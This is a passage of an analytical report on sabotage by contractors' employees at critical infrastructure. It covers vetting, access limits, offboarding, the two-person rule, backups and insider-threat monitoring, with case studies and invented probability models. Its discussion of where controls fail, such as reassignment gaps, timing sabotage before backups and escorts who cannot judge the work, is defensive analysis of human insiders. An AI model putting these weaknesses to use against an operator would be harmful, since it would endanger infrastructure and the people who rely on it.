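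Impostor hires are the extreme case, because they never intended to work for the employer's benefit. North Korea has placed computer specialists in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. She kept company laptops in her home so employers would think the workers were in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Many of the workers got their jobs through staffing agencies or other contracting firms, so the company that gave them access had not hired them directly.

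Most of the known North Korean cases involve wages and stolen data. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of the workers, once discovered, had extorted companies by holding stolen data and code hostage. This is not sabotage, but these workers often have the access sabotage requires. The critical path helps little here, because an impostor who wants to keep his salary has good reason to be punctual and polite. Checking a new technician's identity in person would help more.

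### The case against outsourcing

None of these motives is unique to contractors' employees. The argument that outsourcing makes sabotage likelier rests instead on workers' circumstances, and it combines several claims, some stronger than others.

One claim is that under outsourcing, the contractor sees the worker every day and can notice warning signs, but the operator controls the worker's access to buildings and accounts. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes two cases that fit this claim. In one, a contracting firm supplied a systems administrator to a government agency. A supervisor had raised concerns about his temper, apparently to no effect. The firm offered him a permanent post, withdrew the offer when he failed a drug test, and dismissed him on a Friday without telling the agency. Over the weekend he used an unauthorised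 account he had created earlier to disable the agency's server, which was down for 12 hours.

The other case took place at a facility that manages the flow of electricity. After a dispute, an employer barred a subcontractor from its own premises, but the subcontractor still had access to the client's facility. The subcontractor went there and shut down computers that regulate the exchange of electricity between power grids.

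In both cases the employer knew about the trouble and the client did not, but telling the client would not have been enough. Most of the saboteurs whom Keeney and colleagues studied were employees of the organisation they attacked, so a single employer had both the warnings and the power to cancel access. In 74% of the cases with worrying behaviour, the worker faced consequences for it, and the sabotage happened anyway.

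The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to. Their answer depends on what a contract can't specify. A water utility can require its contractor to have a supervisor on every shift, but it can't usefully require the supervisor to notice that a technician has become withdrawn, because no court could decide whether he should have noticed.

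In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers the quality of the service by *b*(*e*) in ways the contract does not cover. For the good of everyone, the manager should stop when the saving from a little more effort, minus the loss of quality, only just makes up for the effort, so that *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. A private contractor keeps the savings and does not bear the loss of quality, so it continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1. Because each further round of cuts saves less than the one before, the contractor cuts more than it should. It might, for example, give each supervisor twice as many technicians. Every shift would still have the supervisor the contract requires, but he would no longer know the technicians well enough to notice a change in one of them.

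The same model contains an argument for outsourcing. A contractor that thinks of a better way to do the work can bargain for a share of the gain. A government employee gets less, because the government can replace the employee once it has the idea. Outsourcing therefore tends to produce more improvements as well as more harmful cuts, and in the model, whether it is better overall depends on how much harm the cuts do. The paper describes the danger as serious in prisons, where cheaper guards can mean more violence. Supervision of people with privileged access looks similar, although the comparison is not exact. A private operator with its own staff also wants to save money on supervisors, but unlike a contractor, it suffers most of the damage if the saving goes wrong.

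A further claim is that turnover and subcontracting weaken loyalty and vetting. The evidence on vetting is fairly direct. Weiland and colleagues found contractors that had taken on too much work and passed some of it to another firm or to temporary staff, and a few that had employed people with criminal backgrounds or links to the online underworld. The Software Engineering Institute describes an overworked employee of a document-copying company who informally brought in a relative to help. The relative stole a client's trade secrets and posted them online, at a cost of about $25 million. A saboteur could have got in the same way, since neither the copying company nor the client knew the relative was there.

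The claim about loyalty is weaker. A technician who moves between sites every few months may care little about any of them. But on CERT's model he may also be less dangerous, because he expects less and isn't shocked when his contract ends on the agreed date. The risk may be highest when the operator lets a temporary worker believe that a permanent job is coming. Weiland and colleagues list this among the grievances for which contractors took revenge, along with contracts that the client did not renew.

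### How leavers keep their access

A hypothetical example can quantify the remaining claim, that news of departures gets lost between firms. Suppose a technician has 12 separate access rights at a site, including a gate badge, a key to the equipment room, several computer accounts and a remote connection. When he leaves, the operator removes each right on time with probability 0.98, and a mistake with one right doesn't affect the others. The chance of removing all 12 on time is 0.98¹², or about 0.785, so about 22% of leavers keep at least one right for a while. To get that share below 1%, the operator would need to remove each right on time about 99.92% of the time.

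So far this applies equally to the operator's own employees, but outsourcing adds the chance that the operator doesn't hear about the departure. In the water utility example, three firms have to pass the news on. If each does so in time with probability 0.95, the utility hears in time with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. The chance that the utility removes all 12 rights on time drops to 0.857 × 0.785, or about 0.673, and the share of leavers who keep at least one rises from 22% to 33%. The added failures are also worse, because a technician whose departure goes unreported keeps all 12 rights, as Howard kept his full access at Chicago Center.

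These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If a clerk either works through the whole list or forgets it entirely, only 2% of leavers keep anything, but they keep everything. Very few leavers want to do harm, so the result measures the opportunity for sabotage, not how often it happens.

Keeney and colleagues found that in 26% of the sabotage cases they studied, the person was able to attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled his access. In two cases the organisation had deliberately let the leaver keep some access. In the 26 cases where the researchers could find out, 65% of organisations did not change shared passwords when someone left. But in a further 31% of all cases, the person attacked even though the employer had disabled his access. Perfect offboarding would have stopped some of these saboteurs, but not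 the 43% who still had authorised access.

### Do contractors' employees commit more sabotage?

Collections of known cases give a rough idea of how many offenders come from outside firms:

| | Cases | Kinds of offence | Share from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeney and colleagues, 2005** | 49 | Computer sabotage | About 14%, counting contractors, consultants, temporary workers and a subcontractor |
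| **Weiland and colleagues, 2010** | More than 300 | Sabotage, fraud and theft of intellectual property | About 15% (45 people) |
| **Software Engineering Institute, 2019** | Not stated | The same three, and other misuse | 20%, with 7% unknown |

Weiland and colleagues wrote partly in response to a survey in which executives called contractors and temporary staff the greatest internal risk. In CERT's cases, the offenders were much more often organisations' own employees. The apparent rise to 20% by 2019 is hard to interpret because CERT was adding cases and changing its categories.

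Of the 45 people in the 2010 figures, 34 were consultants, temporary workers or contract staff whom the client had taken on individually, and 22 of these (65%) committed sabotage. The other 11 worked for firms that ran a whole service for the client, such as claims processing. None of them committed sabotage, and most committed fraud. Weiland and colleagues suggest that staff of such firms rarely work on the client's site or have enough access to do serious damage.

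That explanation is plausible, but it should not reassure an operator that outsources its maintenance. With only eleven cases, even a random sample containing no sabotage would be consistent with a true share of up to about 24%. Unlike claims processors, a maintenance firm's staff also have access to the equipment. Howard worked for a company that ran a whole network for the FAA, and he was on site every day. The level of access seems to explain CERT's pattern better than who employs the worker. In Keeney and colleagues' study, 90% of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired.

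In-house staff with such access continue to do great damage. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a former infrastructure engineer from New Jersey received 32 months in federal prison for sabotaging the network of the industrial firm that employed him directly. He deleted administrators' accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the company's servers. Keeney and colleagues might well have excluded his case because he demanded money, and their portrait of the vengeful employee leaves out this kind of saboteur.

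The shares in the table are not rates, because nobody has counted how many people in each group had access. Suppose contractors' employees were responsible for 20% of all sabotage. If they made up 20% of the people with privileged access, their rate of sabotage would be the same as that of in-house staff. If they made up 10%, their rate would be 2.25 times as high, and if they made up 40%, it would be less than two-fifths as high. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* reports a collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, but even a large collection can't show rates without a count of the workforce the incidents came from.

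Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison. The city whose employee deleted files to spite the new finance director let him resign, and nobody charged him. An operator may be less forgiving towards another company's technician, which would make contractors' employees look more prone to sabotage than they are. But a contractor that fears losing its client might hide what its employee did.

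The cases indicate that outsourcing creates extra points at which a warning or a notice of dismissal can get lost, and some saboteurs were not stopped at those points. They do not establish that a contractor's employee is more likely to commit sabotage than a member of staff. Operators can reduce the danger of lost warnings and notices without giving up outsourcing.

### What a contract can fix

Much of the remedy is contractual. Weiland and colleagues recommend that contractors' safeguards be at least as good as the client's own, and that the prime contractor pass the client's terms down to every subcontractor. They also recommend limiting the contractor's freedom to subcontract sensitive work. Such a clause would have forbidden the copying company's informal helper, though enforcing it would still have required someone to notice him.

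Vetting clauses are worth having, but background checks have limits. Opexus's checks on the Akhter brothers missed a public conviction, and most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service study had no arrest record. A better clause against impostors would require someone the operator trusts to meet each new worker and compare his face with his identity document.

A requirement to report departures is the easiest contract term to write and probably the most valuable. Weiland and colleagues propose that contractors report the termination of "key employees". That seems too narrow, because a junior technician with a badge may be able to reach as much as his manager, and Howard's assignment ended without a dismissal. A better clause would cover every person with access and every change of assignment, and would require the worker's actual employer to tell the operator directly. Direct notice would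 remove two of the three hand-offs in the earlier calculation.

Timing matters as much as coverage, because a dismissed worker can strike quickly. Muneeb Akhter did so in less than an hour, and the administrator dismissed on a Friday had done so by Monday. When a dismissal is likely to be bitter, the contractor needs to tell the operator before it tells the worker. It need not give its reasons, which may be confidential, since the operator needs only a name and a time to cancel a badge. The operator has a matching duty when it makes the decision itself. Weiland and colleagues advise removing a contractor's access, and changing any shared passwords, at the moment he learns that he will not get the permanent job.

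Audit rights let the operator check whether the other clauses work. CERT said in a 2012 presentation that some organisations already audited their contractors' policies and held contract workers to the same rules as employees. The most useful audit may be a comparison of the operator's list of active badges and accounts with the contractor's current payroll. A monthly comparison would find a technician who left three weeks earlier, but it would have been too slow to stop most of the saboteurs described here, so it can only supplement prompt notice of departures.

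Of the contract terms, liability most directly addresses the problem Hart, Shleifer and Vishny describe. A contractor that must pay for part of the damage its employees do has a reason to supervise them in ways no clause could spell out. That incentive is limited by what the firm owns or can insure. Harris could pay for new network equipment after the Chicago fire, but a small calibration firm facing a bill for the airlines' losses would go bankrupt. The threat of a heavy penalty doesn't seem to deter the saboteurs themselves much. Keeney and colleagues found that 85% had not considered how severe the consequences could be. Liability therefore has to work through the contractor's managers, by giving them a reason to hire carefully and to call the client when they let someone go.

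## Which controls limit what a contractor's employee can damage?

A contract can require an outside firm to vet its workers and report departures, but the operator decides which rooms they may enter, when, and with whom. The rules for US nuclear plants are a good guide to these controls because they are public and detailed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization*, every plant must run a programme against insider threats that also covers its contractors, subcontractors and vendors. The rules took much of their present form from the commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which built on orders it issued after the attacks of September 2001.

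The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed loosening these requirements. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would replace many detailed requirements with general objectives. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final version. Until then, the existing requirements apply.

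### Vetting and its renewal

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires background checks before a worker may walk around a US nuclear plant alone. Investigators check his identity, credit record and criminal history, and speak to references from outside his family and household. They also question his employers from the past three years, including every employer in the most recent year, however short the job. He takes a psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews him if the results raise concern or his job is critical to safety or security. The same rules apply to anyone who could harm the plant's safety from a computer elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's support engineer who never visits.

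A contractor may carry out these checks, but only the plant can grant access. The plant must audit off-site contractors' vetting about once a year, which the proposal would change to every two years. The law also requires the plant's contracts to let it audit their subcontractors without warning, a flow-down clause that a water utility would have to negotiate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that plants find it harder to observe contractors' work than their own.

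The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022), which covers energy, transport, water and several other sectors, is less demanding. It requires member states to set the conditions under which an operator may request a background check on someone who has a sensitive role or has on-site or remote access to its premises or control systems. The check must confirm the person's identity and look for offences relevant to the job. Operators must consider outside firms' staff when they decide which roles are critical. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators it covers, and an operator's main duties begin ten months after it is notified, so many operators don't yet have to comply.

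Vetting can stop an impostor, or someone whose record already gives cause for concern. US nuclear plants also share lists of people they have denied access. Someone on these lists can't enter another plant, even with an escort, without first going through full vetting.

But most saboteurs in the Secret Service study had a grievance about work, and a check before hiring can't find a grievance that develops later. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, warns managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. US plants repeat the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for people such as guards, reactor operators and network administrators. If an arrest is equally likely at any time, a five-year cycle leaves it undiscovered for two and a half years on average. Workers must therefore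 report their own arrests promptly, which relies on the honesty of the people being checked.

The proposal might improve security on this point. It would let plants join an FBI service that automatically reports new criminal activity, and plants that joined could run their own periodic checks less often. It would also end repeat credit checks, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks have added little.

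US plants also run fitness-for-duty programmes, which limit working hours and test for drugs and alcohol. Some 35 years of results show that contractors' workers test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. Unlike the collections of sabotage cases, these results include the number of people tested, so the two groups' rates can be compared. They are weak evidence about sabotage, because a technician who wants revenge may be sober. The commission cites them in its proposal to cut the annual random testing rate from 50% to 25% for most of the plants' own employees but not for contractors' workers.

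### Access for the task and the hour

An operator can limit what even a trusted worker can reach. US nuclear plants have a fenced protected area, and within it locked vital areas for equipment whose loss could endanger the public. Each plant keeps a list of the people who need to enter each vital area, and the manager who directs their work must reapprove it at least every 31 days. If the manager checks the names, a mechanic whose job has ended should come off the list even if nobody reports his departure. The proposal would allow less frequent approval at plants that join the FBI's service.

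Limits on time can be much tighter. Suppose a technician spends four hours a month servicing a cabinet. A badge that always works lets him reach it during all 720 hours of a 30-day month. Restricting the badge to the booked visit removes 99.4% of those hours. The danger falls by much less, because he can still do damage during the visit, but colleagues will know he was there and he will be the obvious suspect. A card that worked only during scheduled shifts would also have kept Brian Howard out of Chicago Center on the morning of the fire.

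The best-known rules for remote work are the security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are mandatory for much of the continent's power grid. One, CIP-005, requires operators of the more important control systems to be able to see when a vendor is connected and to cut the connection. Another, CIP-004, requires them to check every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation on file. It allows up to 15 months between checks that each person's access rights still match their job, much longer than the nuclear plants' 31 days.

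Limits on access tend to erode. A manager who doesn't want to be called at night approves more access than the job needs, and a technician who changes assignments gains new access rights while keeping the old ones. Emergencies create another gap because plants must be able to let people in quickly, and a saboteur may know how to cause an emergency.

An employee's knowledge is harder to take away than their access. The International Atomic Energy Agency's non-binding guide for governments, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), lists access, authority and knowledge as an insider's advantages over an outsider. A worker confined to one room still knows which equipment matters and when people check it. Confining workers this way works best if nothing in the room is enough on its own to cause serious harm.

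### Escorts

Full vetting takes too long for an electrician who is needed for one day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* lets such a person into a plant with an escort. The plant checks his photo identification, records his employer and the purpose of his visit, and gives him a badge that shows he needs an escort. The escort must have passed the vetting for every area they enter and have a way to call security. If the visitor is there to work, the escort must also be "generally knowledgeable" about the work.

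How much protection an escort provides depends largely on whether he understands the visitor's work. Almost any escort can keep an electrician out of the next room, but one who has never programmed a pump controller can't tell a routine update from a harmful one, so the visitor could sabotage the pump in front of him. An operator can reduce this problem by choosing an engineer as the escort, or by giving the escort a list of the expected steps and telling him to stop anything else.

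The rule lets each plant decide how many visitors one escort may watch. If an escort oversees five workers in different parts of a room and can look at only one at a time, the average worker is unwatched at least 80% of the time. The escort's presence may still deter a worker who doesn't know when the escort will look.

The proposal would rely more on escorts. People who build the safety and security systems of a new reactor must now be in a drug and alcohol programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would let the builder escort them instead, as it has allowed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia since 2019. The change makes sense for a worker on site for two days, but an escort may be a poor defence against sabotage during construction. A bad weld could stay hidden until the plant is running if other workers have built over it.

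### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to watch each other, whereas an escort watches a visitor. US nuclear plants are required to apply the rule to everyone in vital areas only when they have credible information about a threat to the site, and each person must then stay in the other's line of sight. Some narrower versions always apply. For example, the operator in one of a plant's two alarm stations can't change the status of a sensor or disable a lock on a protected or vital area without the agreement of the operator in the other. A proposal would move detailed access requirements for different parts of a plant into voluntary guidance, possibly including the two-person rule for vital areas.

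The two-person rule is easy to overestimate because its benefit depends on how often a loyal partner notices what a saboteur is doing and stops it. Suppose that one worker in 10,000 would commit sabotage if given the chance. The probability that two workers chosen at random are both saboteurs is one in 100 million, so the rule would make sabotage 10,000 times rarer if loyal partners always caught and stopped it, and would achieve less if they sometimes failed.

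Let *q* be the chance that a worker is a saboteur, *c* the chance that his partner colludes with him, and *d* the chance that a partner who doesn't collude stops him. The chance of successful sabotage is then

*q* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)].

Take *q* as 0.0001, *c* as 1% and *d* as 60%. All three figures are invented. The part in brackets is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4, or 0.406, so the rule reduces the risk by about 59%. Changing the assumptions shows which of them matters most:

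| Chance that a loyal partner stops the saboteur | Chance that the partner colludes | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 406 |
| 60% | 0% | 400 |
| 60% | 5% | 430 |
| 90% | 1% | 109 |
| 30% | 1% | 703 |

Raising the partner's chance of stopping the saboteur from 60% to 90% would prevent another 297 successes per 1,000 attempts, whereas eliminating collusion would prevent only six. An operator would therefore gain more by making sure that the second person understands the work, has nothing else to do at the time and can halt the job without asking anyone. Rotating the pairs to prevent collusion is also sensible, but it would help less.

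How often a second person notices a problem depends on how easy the problem is to see. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues had nurses treat simulated patients, some checking the drugs alone and others in pairs. All the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the nurses who worked alone. But only 33% of the pairs caught a wrong dose, which they could find only by redoing the calculation, compared with 9% of those who worked alone. Nobody in the trial was trying to hide the errors, as a saboteur would.

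The 59% reduction in risk also assumes that the partner already had access to the equipment, so the rule adds no potential saboteurs. If the operator instead brings in a new person for each job, twice as many people can reach the equipment, and the risk falls by only 19% (2 × 0.406 = 0.812). If these new partners stop fewer than about half of all attempts, the risk is higher than if everyone worked alone.

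### When more guards mean less security

Sagan made a broader version of this point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear plants. He argued that additional guards can lower security in several ways. Most directly, one of them may be the threat. If one guard in 10,000 would help an attacker, a force of ten has a 0.1% chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 50 has a chance of about 0.5%. Guards may also become less careful when they expect others to catch what they miss, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

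Bunn and Sagan also warn managers not to assume that insiders never conspire. Two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards acted together to kill her in 1984. Collusion hardly affects the calculation above because the assumed rate is low, but a shared political or religious cause can make it much more common.

One reply to Sagan is that he shows how extra guards could do harm, but not that they usually do. If one more guard cuts the yearly chance of a successful outside attack from 0.10% to 0.05%, and there is a 0.01% chance that he is a traitor, the plant is safer with him, even if a traitor would always succeed. Sagan's concern is stronger where the danger comes mainly from insiders, as in a locked equipment room that few outsiders could find.

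An additional person who can refuse a command but can't issue one adds a check without adding another potential saboteur. The rule for alarm stations partly achieves this, because neither operator can disable a lock without the other's agreement. A data centre could have an engineer in another city approve changes to its cooling system without giving him an account that could make them. Carelessness is harder to prevent, but it helps if each person has to record what he found before he sees the other's answer.

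### Removing access

NERC's CIP-004 sets the most precise deadlines for removing a departing employee's access. Version 7, in force since January 2024, requires operators of the more important grid control systems to begin removing a person's unescorted physical access and remote access when his employment ends, and to finish within 24 hours. The 24 hours run from the termination itself, so a contractor that reports a dismissal late can put the operator in breach. The operator has 30 days to change the passwords for shared accounts on the most important systems. By then the former employee should have no way to reach the login screen, unless he has kept a connection that nobody else knows about, as prosecutors allege in the Discovery Bay case.

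Twenty-four hours is a reasonable limit for revoking access after an ordinary resignation, but far too long after a hostile dismissal like Muneeb Akhter's. Operators should treat it only as a fallback.

The standard is weaker on reassignment. The operator must remove access by the end of the day after it decides that the person no longer needs it, but that deadline doesn't require it to decide promptly. US nuclear plants must disable keys and codes after a dismissal on bad terms, but that requirement doesn't cover a technician who moves to another site on good terms. The monthly review of the vital-area list might identify him. But Howard acted eight days after his last shift, and a review every 31 days has only about a 26% chance of falling within any given eight days.

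A badge that expires on the last scheduled day would work better than one that stays active until someone cancels it. If a firm in the chain forgets to pass on an extension, a technician who is still working there is locked out and will soon complain. Expiry doesn't help when an employee is suddenly dismissed, so the operator still needs the contractor to call.

NERC's CIP-013 standard requires an operator's purchasing plan to cover notice from vendors when one of their employees should no longer have access. The standard doesn't make the operator responsible for the contract terms it gets or for whether the vendor keeps to them, so an operator could ask for prompt notice, fail to get it and still comply.

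### What strong controls missed at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 somebody at the Doel nuclear power station near Antwerp deliberately drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of its newest reactor, Doel 4. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation was released, but the reactor didn't return to service until December, and the incident is estimated to have cost more than $100 million. Belgian investigators have never publicly established who did it, or whether that person worked for the operator, Electrabel, or for a contractor.

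Whoever it was had got past much stronger controls than those at Chicago Center or Opexus, since nuclear plants vet the people they let in and record their movements. The weakness seems to have been in which equipment the controls protected. The turbine, which turns steam into electricity, is outside the nuclear part of the plant, so damage to it is mainly an economic loss. US rules have the same priorities. They require plants to design their protection to prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, and an operator could achieve both and still lose a turbine.

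Hundreds of people may have good reason to be on a nuclear site on a working day, and a gate log can't show which of them touched a particular piece of equipment. After the sabotage, Electrabel reportedly added cameras and stopped people from entering some parts of the plant alone.

Vetting at Doel had also failed in another case. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn et al., 2016) reports that a contractor's technician with clearance to enter Doel 4's vital areas left Belgium in late 2012 to fight for an extremist group in Syria. He had passed a background check, which either missed his views or took place before he formed them. He left well before the August 2014 sabotage, and investigators have not tied him to it.

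The controls at Doel may have deterred or kept out other people, but nobody knows how many. The automatic shutdown limited the harm on the day, and it didn't depend on anyone identifying the saboteur.

### Separation and recovery

A person with access to both a system and its backup can disable both, just as a flood can disable both a main pump and its backup. An operator can lower that risk by giving different people access to the system and its backup.

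Suppose again that one worker in 10,000 is a saboteur, and that in 1% of cases he could persuade his counterpart on the other pump to join him. If one technician maintains both pumps, the chance of losing both to sabotage is one in 10,000. If each pump has its own technician with no access to the other, the chance is about 0.0001 × 0.01 for each technician, or one in 500,000 in total. Separation therefore cuts the risk by 98%, compared with 59% for the two-person rule with the same invented figures. It does better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the sabotage. A single saboteur can still disable one pump, and this is twice as likely with two technicians, but the other pump keeps running.

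The technicians also need to be independent in other ways. Two crews from the same contractor may lose their jobs on the same day and share a grievance. A supervisor with keys to both rooms, or one computer that controls both pumps, would undo the separation.

Safety devices can limit the damage in a similar way if they don't rely on the system they protect. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, whatever the control computer commands. Someone who has taken over the computer can stop production, but he can't burst the tank unless he also tampers with the valve. The protection is weaker if the same maintenance firm services both the computer and the valve.

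An offline backup that nobody can delete over the network limits how much data a contractor's employee can destroy. If an administrator's account can erase both the original and the backup, the backup protects against a broken disk but not against the administrator. If an operator makes an offline copy every 24 hours, a random fault destroys 12 hours of work on average, but a saboteur can destroy up to 24 hours of work by waiting until just before the next copy.

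This cap assumes that the operator notices at once. If someone quietly alters a water utility's chlorine-dosing program in March and the utility finds out in June, a month of daily backups will hold only altered copies. The operator needs to keep some copies for longer than sabotage is likely to stay hidden, and a trusted version to compare them with.

Backups also need rehearsal, or they may prove unusable when needed, as Chicago Center's spare facility did. NERC's CIP-009 requires operators of important grid control systems to test their recovery plans at least every 15 months, although a tabletop discussion counts as a test. For the most important systems, they must also run a realistic exercise every three years. They must also check that a sample of their recovery information is usable, which takes little effort and would expose many bad backups.

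Good design can make some vetting unnecessary. In its proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks plants that choose the new approach to look for "achievable target sets", combinations of equipment that an attacker could disable to cause a release of radiation above set limits. Some new reactors may have none, even if nobody steps in to stop the attack. Those reactors could follow the lighter rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, which requires no psychological assessments. This is reasonable for limiting radiation, but the saboteur at Doel 4 caused a huge loss without releasing any.

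### What has been tested

Very little of the evidence for these controls comes from controlled comparisons. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned some plants to use a two-person rule and compared their rate of sabotage with that of plants without one. Such a trial would be impractical. If sabotage happens at one site in 1,000 each year, a trial with 500 sites in each group would average one case every two years in the group without the rule. Even if the rule halved the risk, it would take decades to show this.

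The case for most controls rests on reasoning, expert judgement and investigations of failures. Separation is better supported than the others, because engineers can test whether a backup works without waiting for sabotage to happen.

Operators could also measure parts of the other controls. Nuclear plants already check their drug-testing laboratories by sending them at least ten samples of known content each quarter, disguised as ordinary ones. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this uncovers poor laboratory work every year. A plant could similarly ask trusted technicians to make harmless unauthorised changes in front of their partners or escorts, and record how often anyone objects. Fifty such trials would give a rough estimate of *d*, the most important number in the two-person calculation. The estimate might be too high, since a real saboteur would take more care to hide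 the change.

### Cost, delay and fairness

The two-person rule is expensive because it requires extra labour every day. Suppose a plant needs a second technician for 4,000 hours a year at $60 an hour, or $240,000 a year. If a successful act of sabotage would cost $100 million and the rule prevents 59% of attempts, it pays for itself where the plant would otherwise suffer such sabotage more than once in about 250 years. If the rule covered ten times as many hours without preventing more damage, it would pay for itself only where the plant would otherwise suffer such sabotage more than once in about 25 years. That is a good reason to reserve the rule for the few tasks in which one person could do enormous harm.

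The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that its whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it values future savings. Most of that can't be attributed to controls on insiders, because the proposal also covers armed guards, the storage of spent fuel and other matters. The estimate still shows that the present rules are expensive, and they also cause delays. A contractor can't easily send a replacement at short notice if the new worker needs weeks of checks, and a repair that waits for a cleared technician can make a plant less safe.

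Workers bear some of the burden of these controls. Being denied access is particularly serious for a contractor's employee who moves between nuclear plants, because the shared lists can shut him out of all of them. The Code of Federal Regulations gives him a right to know the grounds, to offer further information and to have an impartial review. But the plant's own management carries out the review, and he can't have access while it continues. He must also consent to the checks, although this consent means little because he loses the job if he refuses.

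The checks may be unfair to people who pose no danger. Debt can follow an illness or a divorce, and an arrest isn't a conviction. The European directive limits criminal checks to offences relevant to the post and requires every check to be proportionate and strictly necessary. US nuclear rules allow a much wider inquiry into a worker's finances and psychology. Fairness also matters for security, because workers who expect an honest report to end their careers will hide their own troubles and keep quiet about a colleague's.

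Separation, expiry dates and offline backups impose far less on workers than vetting does, because they apply to everyone with the same role and don't require judging anyone's character. An operator that has limited what one person can destroy can be more forgiving about a bad credit record.

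## Can monitoring catch a saboteur before the damage is done?

A technician with a valid badge and a booked visit can still wreck the pump he came to service. Monitoring may let the operator notice the damage before anyone needs the pump. It has a good record of providing evidence after sabotage but a much weaker record of preventing it, partly because saboteurs are so rare that almost every alarm concerns someone innocent.

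### What an operator can watch

Each of the usual sources can turn up something odd that has a harmless explanation:

| Source | What might look wrong | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Badge records** | A cooling technician enters the battery room at 2 a.m. | An emergency call-out |
| **Commands by privileged users** | An administrator creates a new account | The contractor has hired someone |
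| **Equipment settings** | A pump's pressure limit is 20% higher than last week | An engineer fitted a stronger pump |
| **Inspection after work** | A valve is closed that the drawing shows open | The drawing is out of date |
| **Colleagues' reports** | A technician says the site "deserves what's coming" | A bad joke |

Settings and inspections are easier to judge because they concern the equipment rather than the person. A water utility can keep an approved copy of its chlorine-dosing program and compare it every night with the one the plant is running. If the two versions differ and no work order explains the change, an engineer corrects the program, regardless of who changed it or why. The comparison also catches honest mistakes. It fails if the person who altered the program can also alter the approved copy.

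An inspection after maintenance has similar advantages if the inspector didn't do the work and runs the machine instead of reading the signed sheet. But a bearing that somebody has damaged slightly may pass the test and fail weeks later.

### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection compares a technician's working day with past days, because there is no approved copy to compare it with. The software builds a baseline of normal behaviour, then scores each new day by its distance from that baseline. If a technician opens the equipment room four times a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 1.5, a day with ten entries is (10 − 4) / 1.5, or four standard deviations, above his average. The software ranks everyone's scores, and analysts investigate from the top of the list for as long as they have time. They might look for a work order,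 telephone the technician's supervisor or ask the technician.

Ranking is necessary because extreme readings are common in a large workforce. If the measurements followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of them would be more than three standard deviations above average. An operator that tracked 20 daily measurements for each of 5,000 workers would get about 135 such readings a day by chance.

Recent detectors use more elaborate scores. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) divides each person's computer activity into periods of about a day and trains a neural network to reproduce ordinary periods. The worse the network reproduces a new period, the higher the score. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) writes out each day as text and has a language model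 predict it piece by piece. The day's score is the average of −log *p* over all the pieces, where *p* is the probability the model gave each piece before seeing it.

A reliable baseline of normal behavior is hard to establish for contractors' employees. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes training a detector only on data free of anomalies. An operator can't be sure that its own logs meet that condition, and a secret remote connection that somebody has used for months will look normal. A contractor's employee may also have only a week of history at the site, and if he comes in only when something breaks, his hours will never be regular. The operator can compare him with others in his trade, but he may then get a high anomaly score just for being new.

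### The base-rate problem

Suppose 5,000 contractors' employees work at an operator's sites, and one of them will commit sabotage this year. If a detector has a 90% chance of flagging that person and flags 1% of the innocent employees over the year, it will flag about 50 innocent people, and about 1.8% of its flags will be correct (0.9 / (0.9 + 50)).

Most detectors score workers every day, not once a year. If 1% is the daily false-alarm rate, the detector produces about 50 false flags a day, or 12,500 over 250 working days. The average innocent worker is flagged two or three times a year, and about one flag in 14,000 correctly identifies a saboteur. If each flag takes half an hour to check, three analysts will have to work full time to find at most one saboteur a year.

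*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate is therefore what limits a detector's performance. In the yearly example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the share of flags that are correct only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth increases it to 15%.

An operator can also watch fewer people, or wait for a second sign before acting. In the table, each sign appears in 90% of saboteurs and 1% of innocent people. All the figures are invented.

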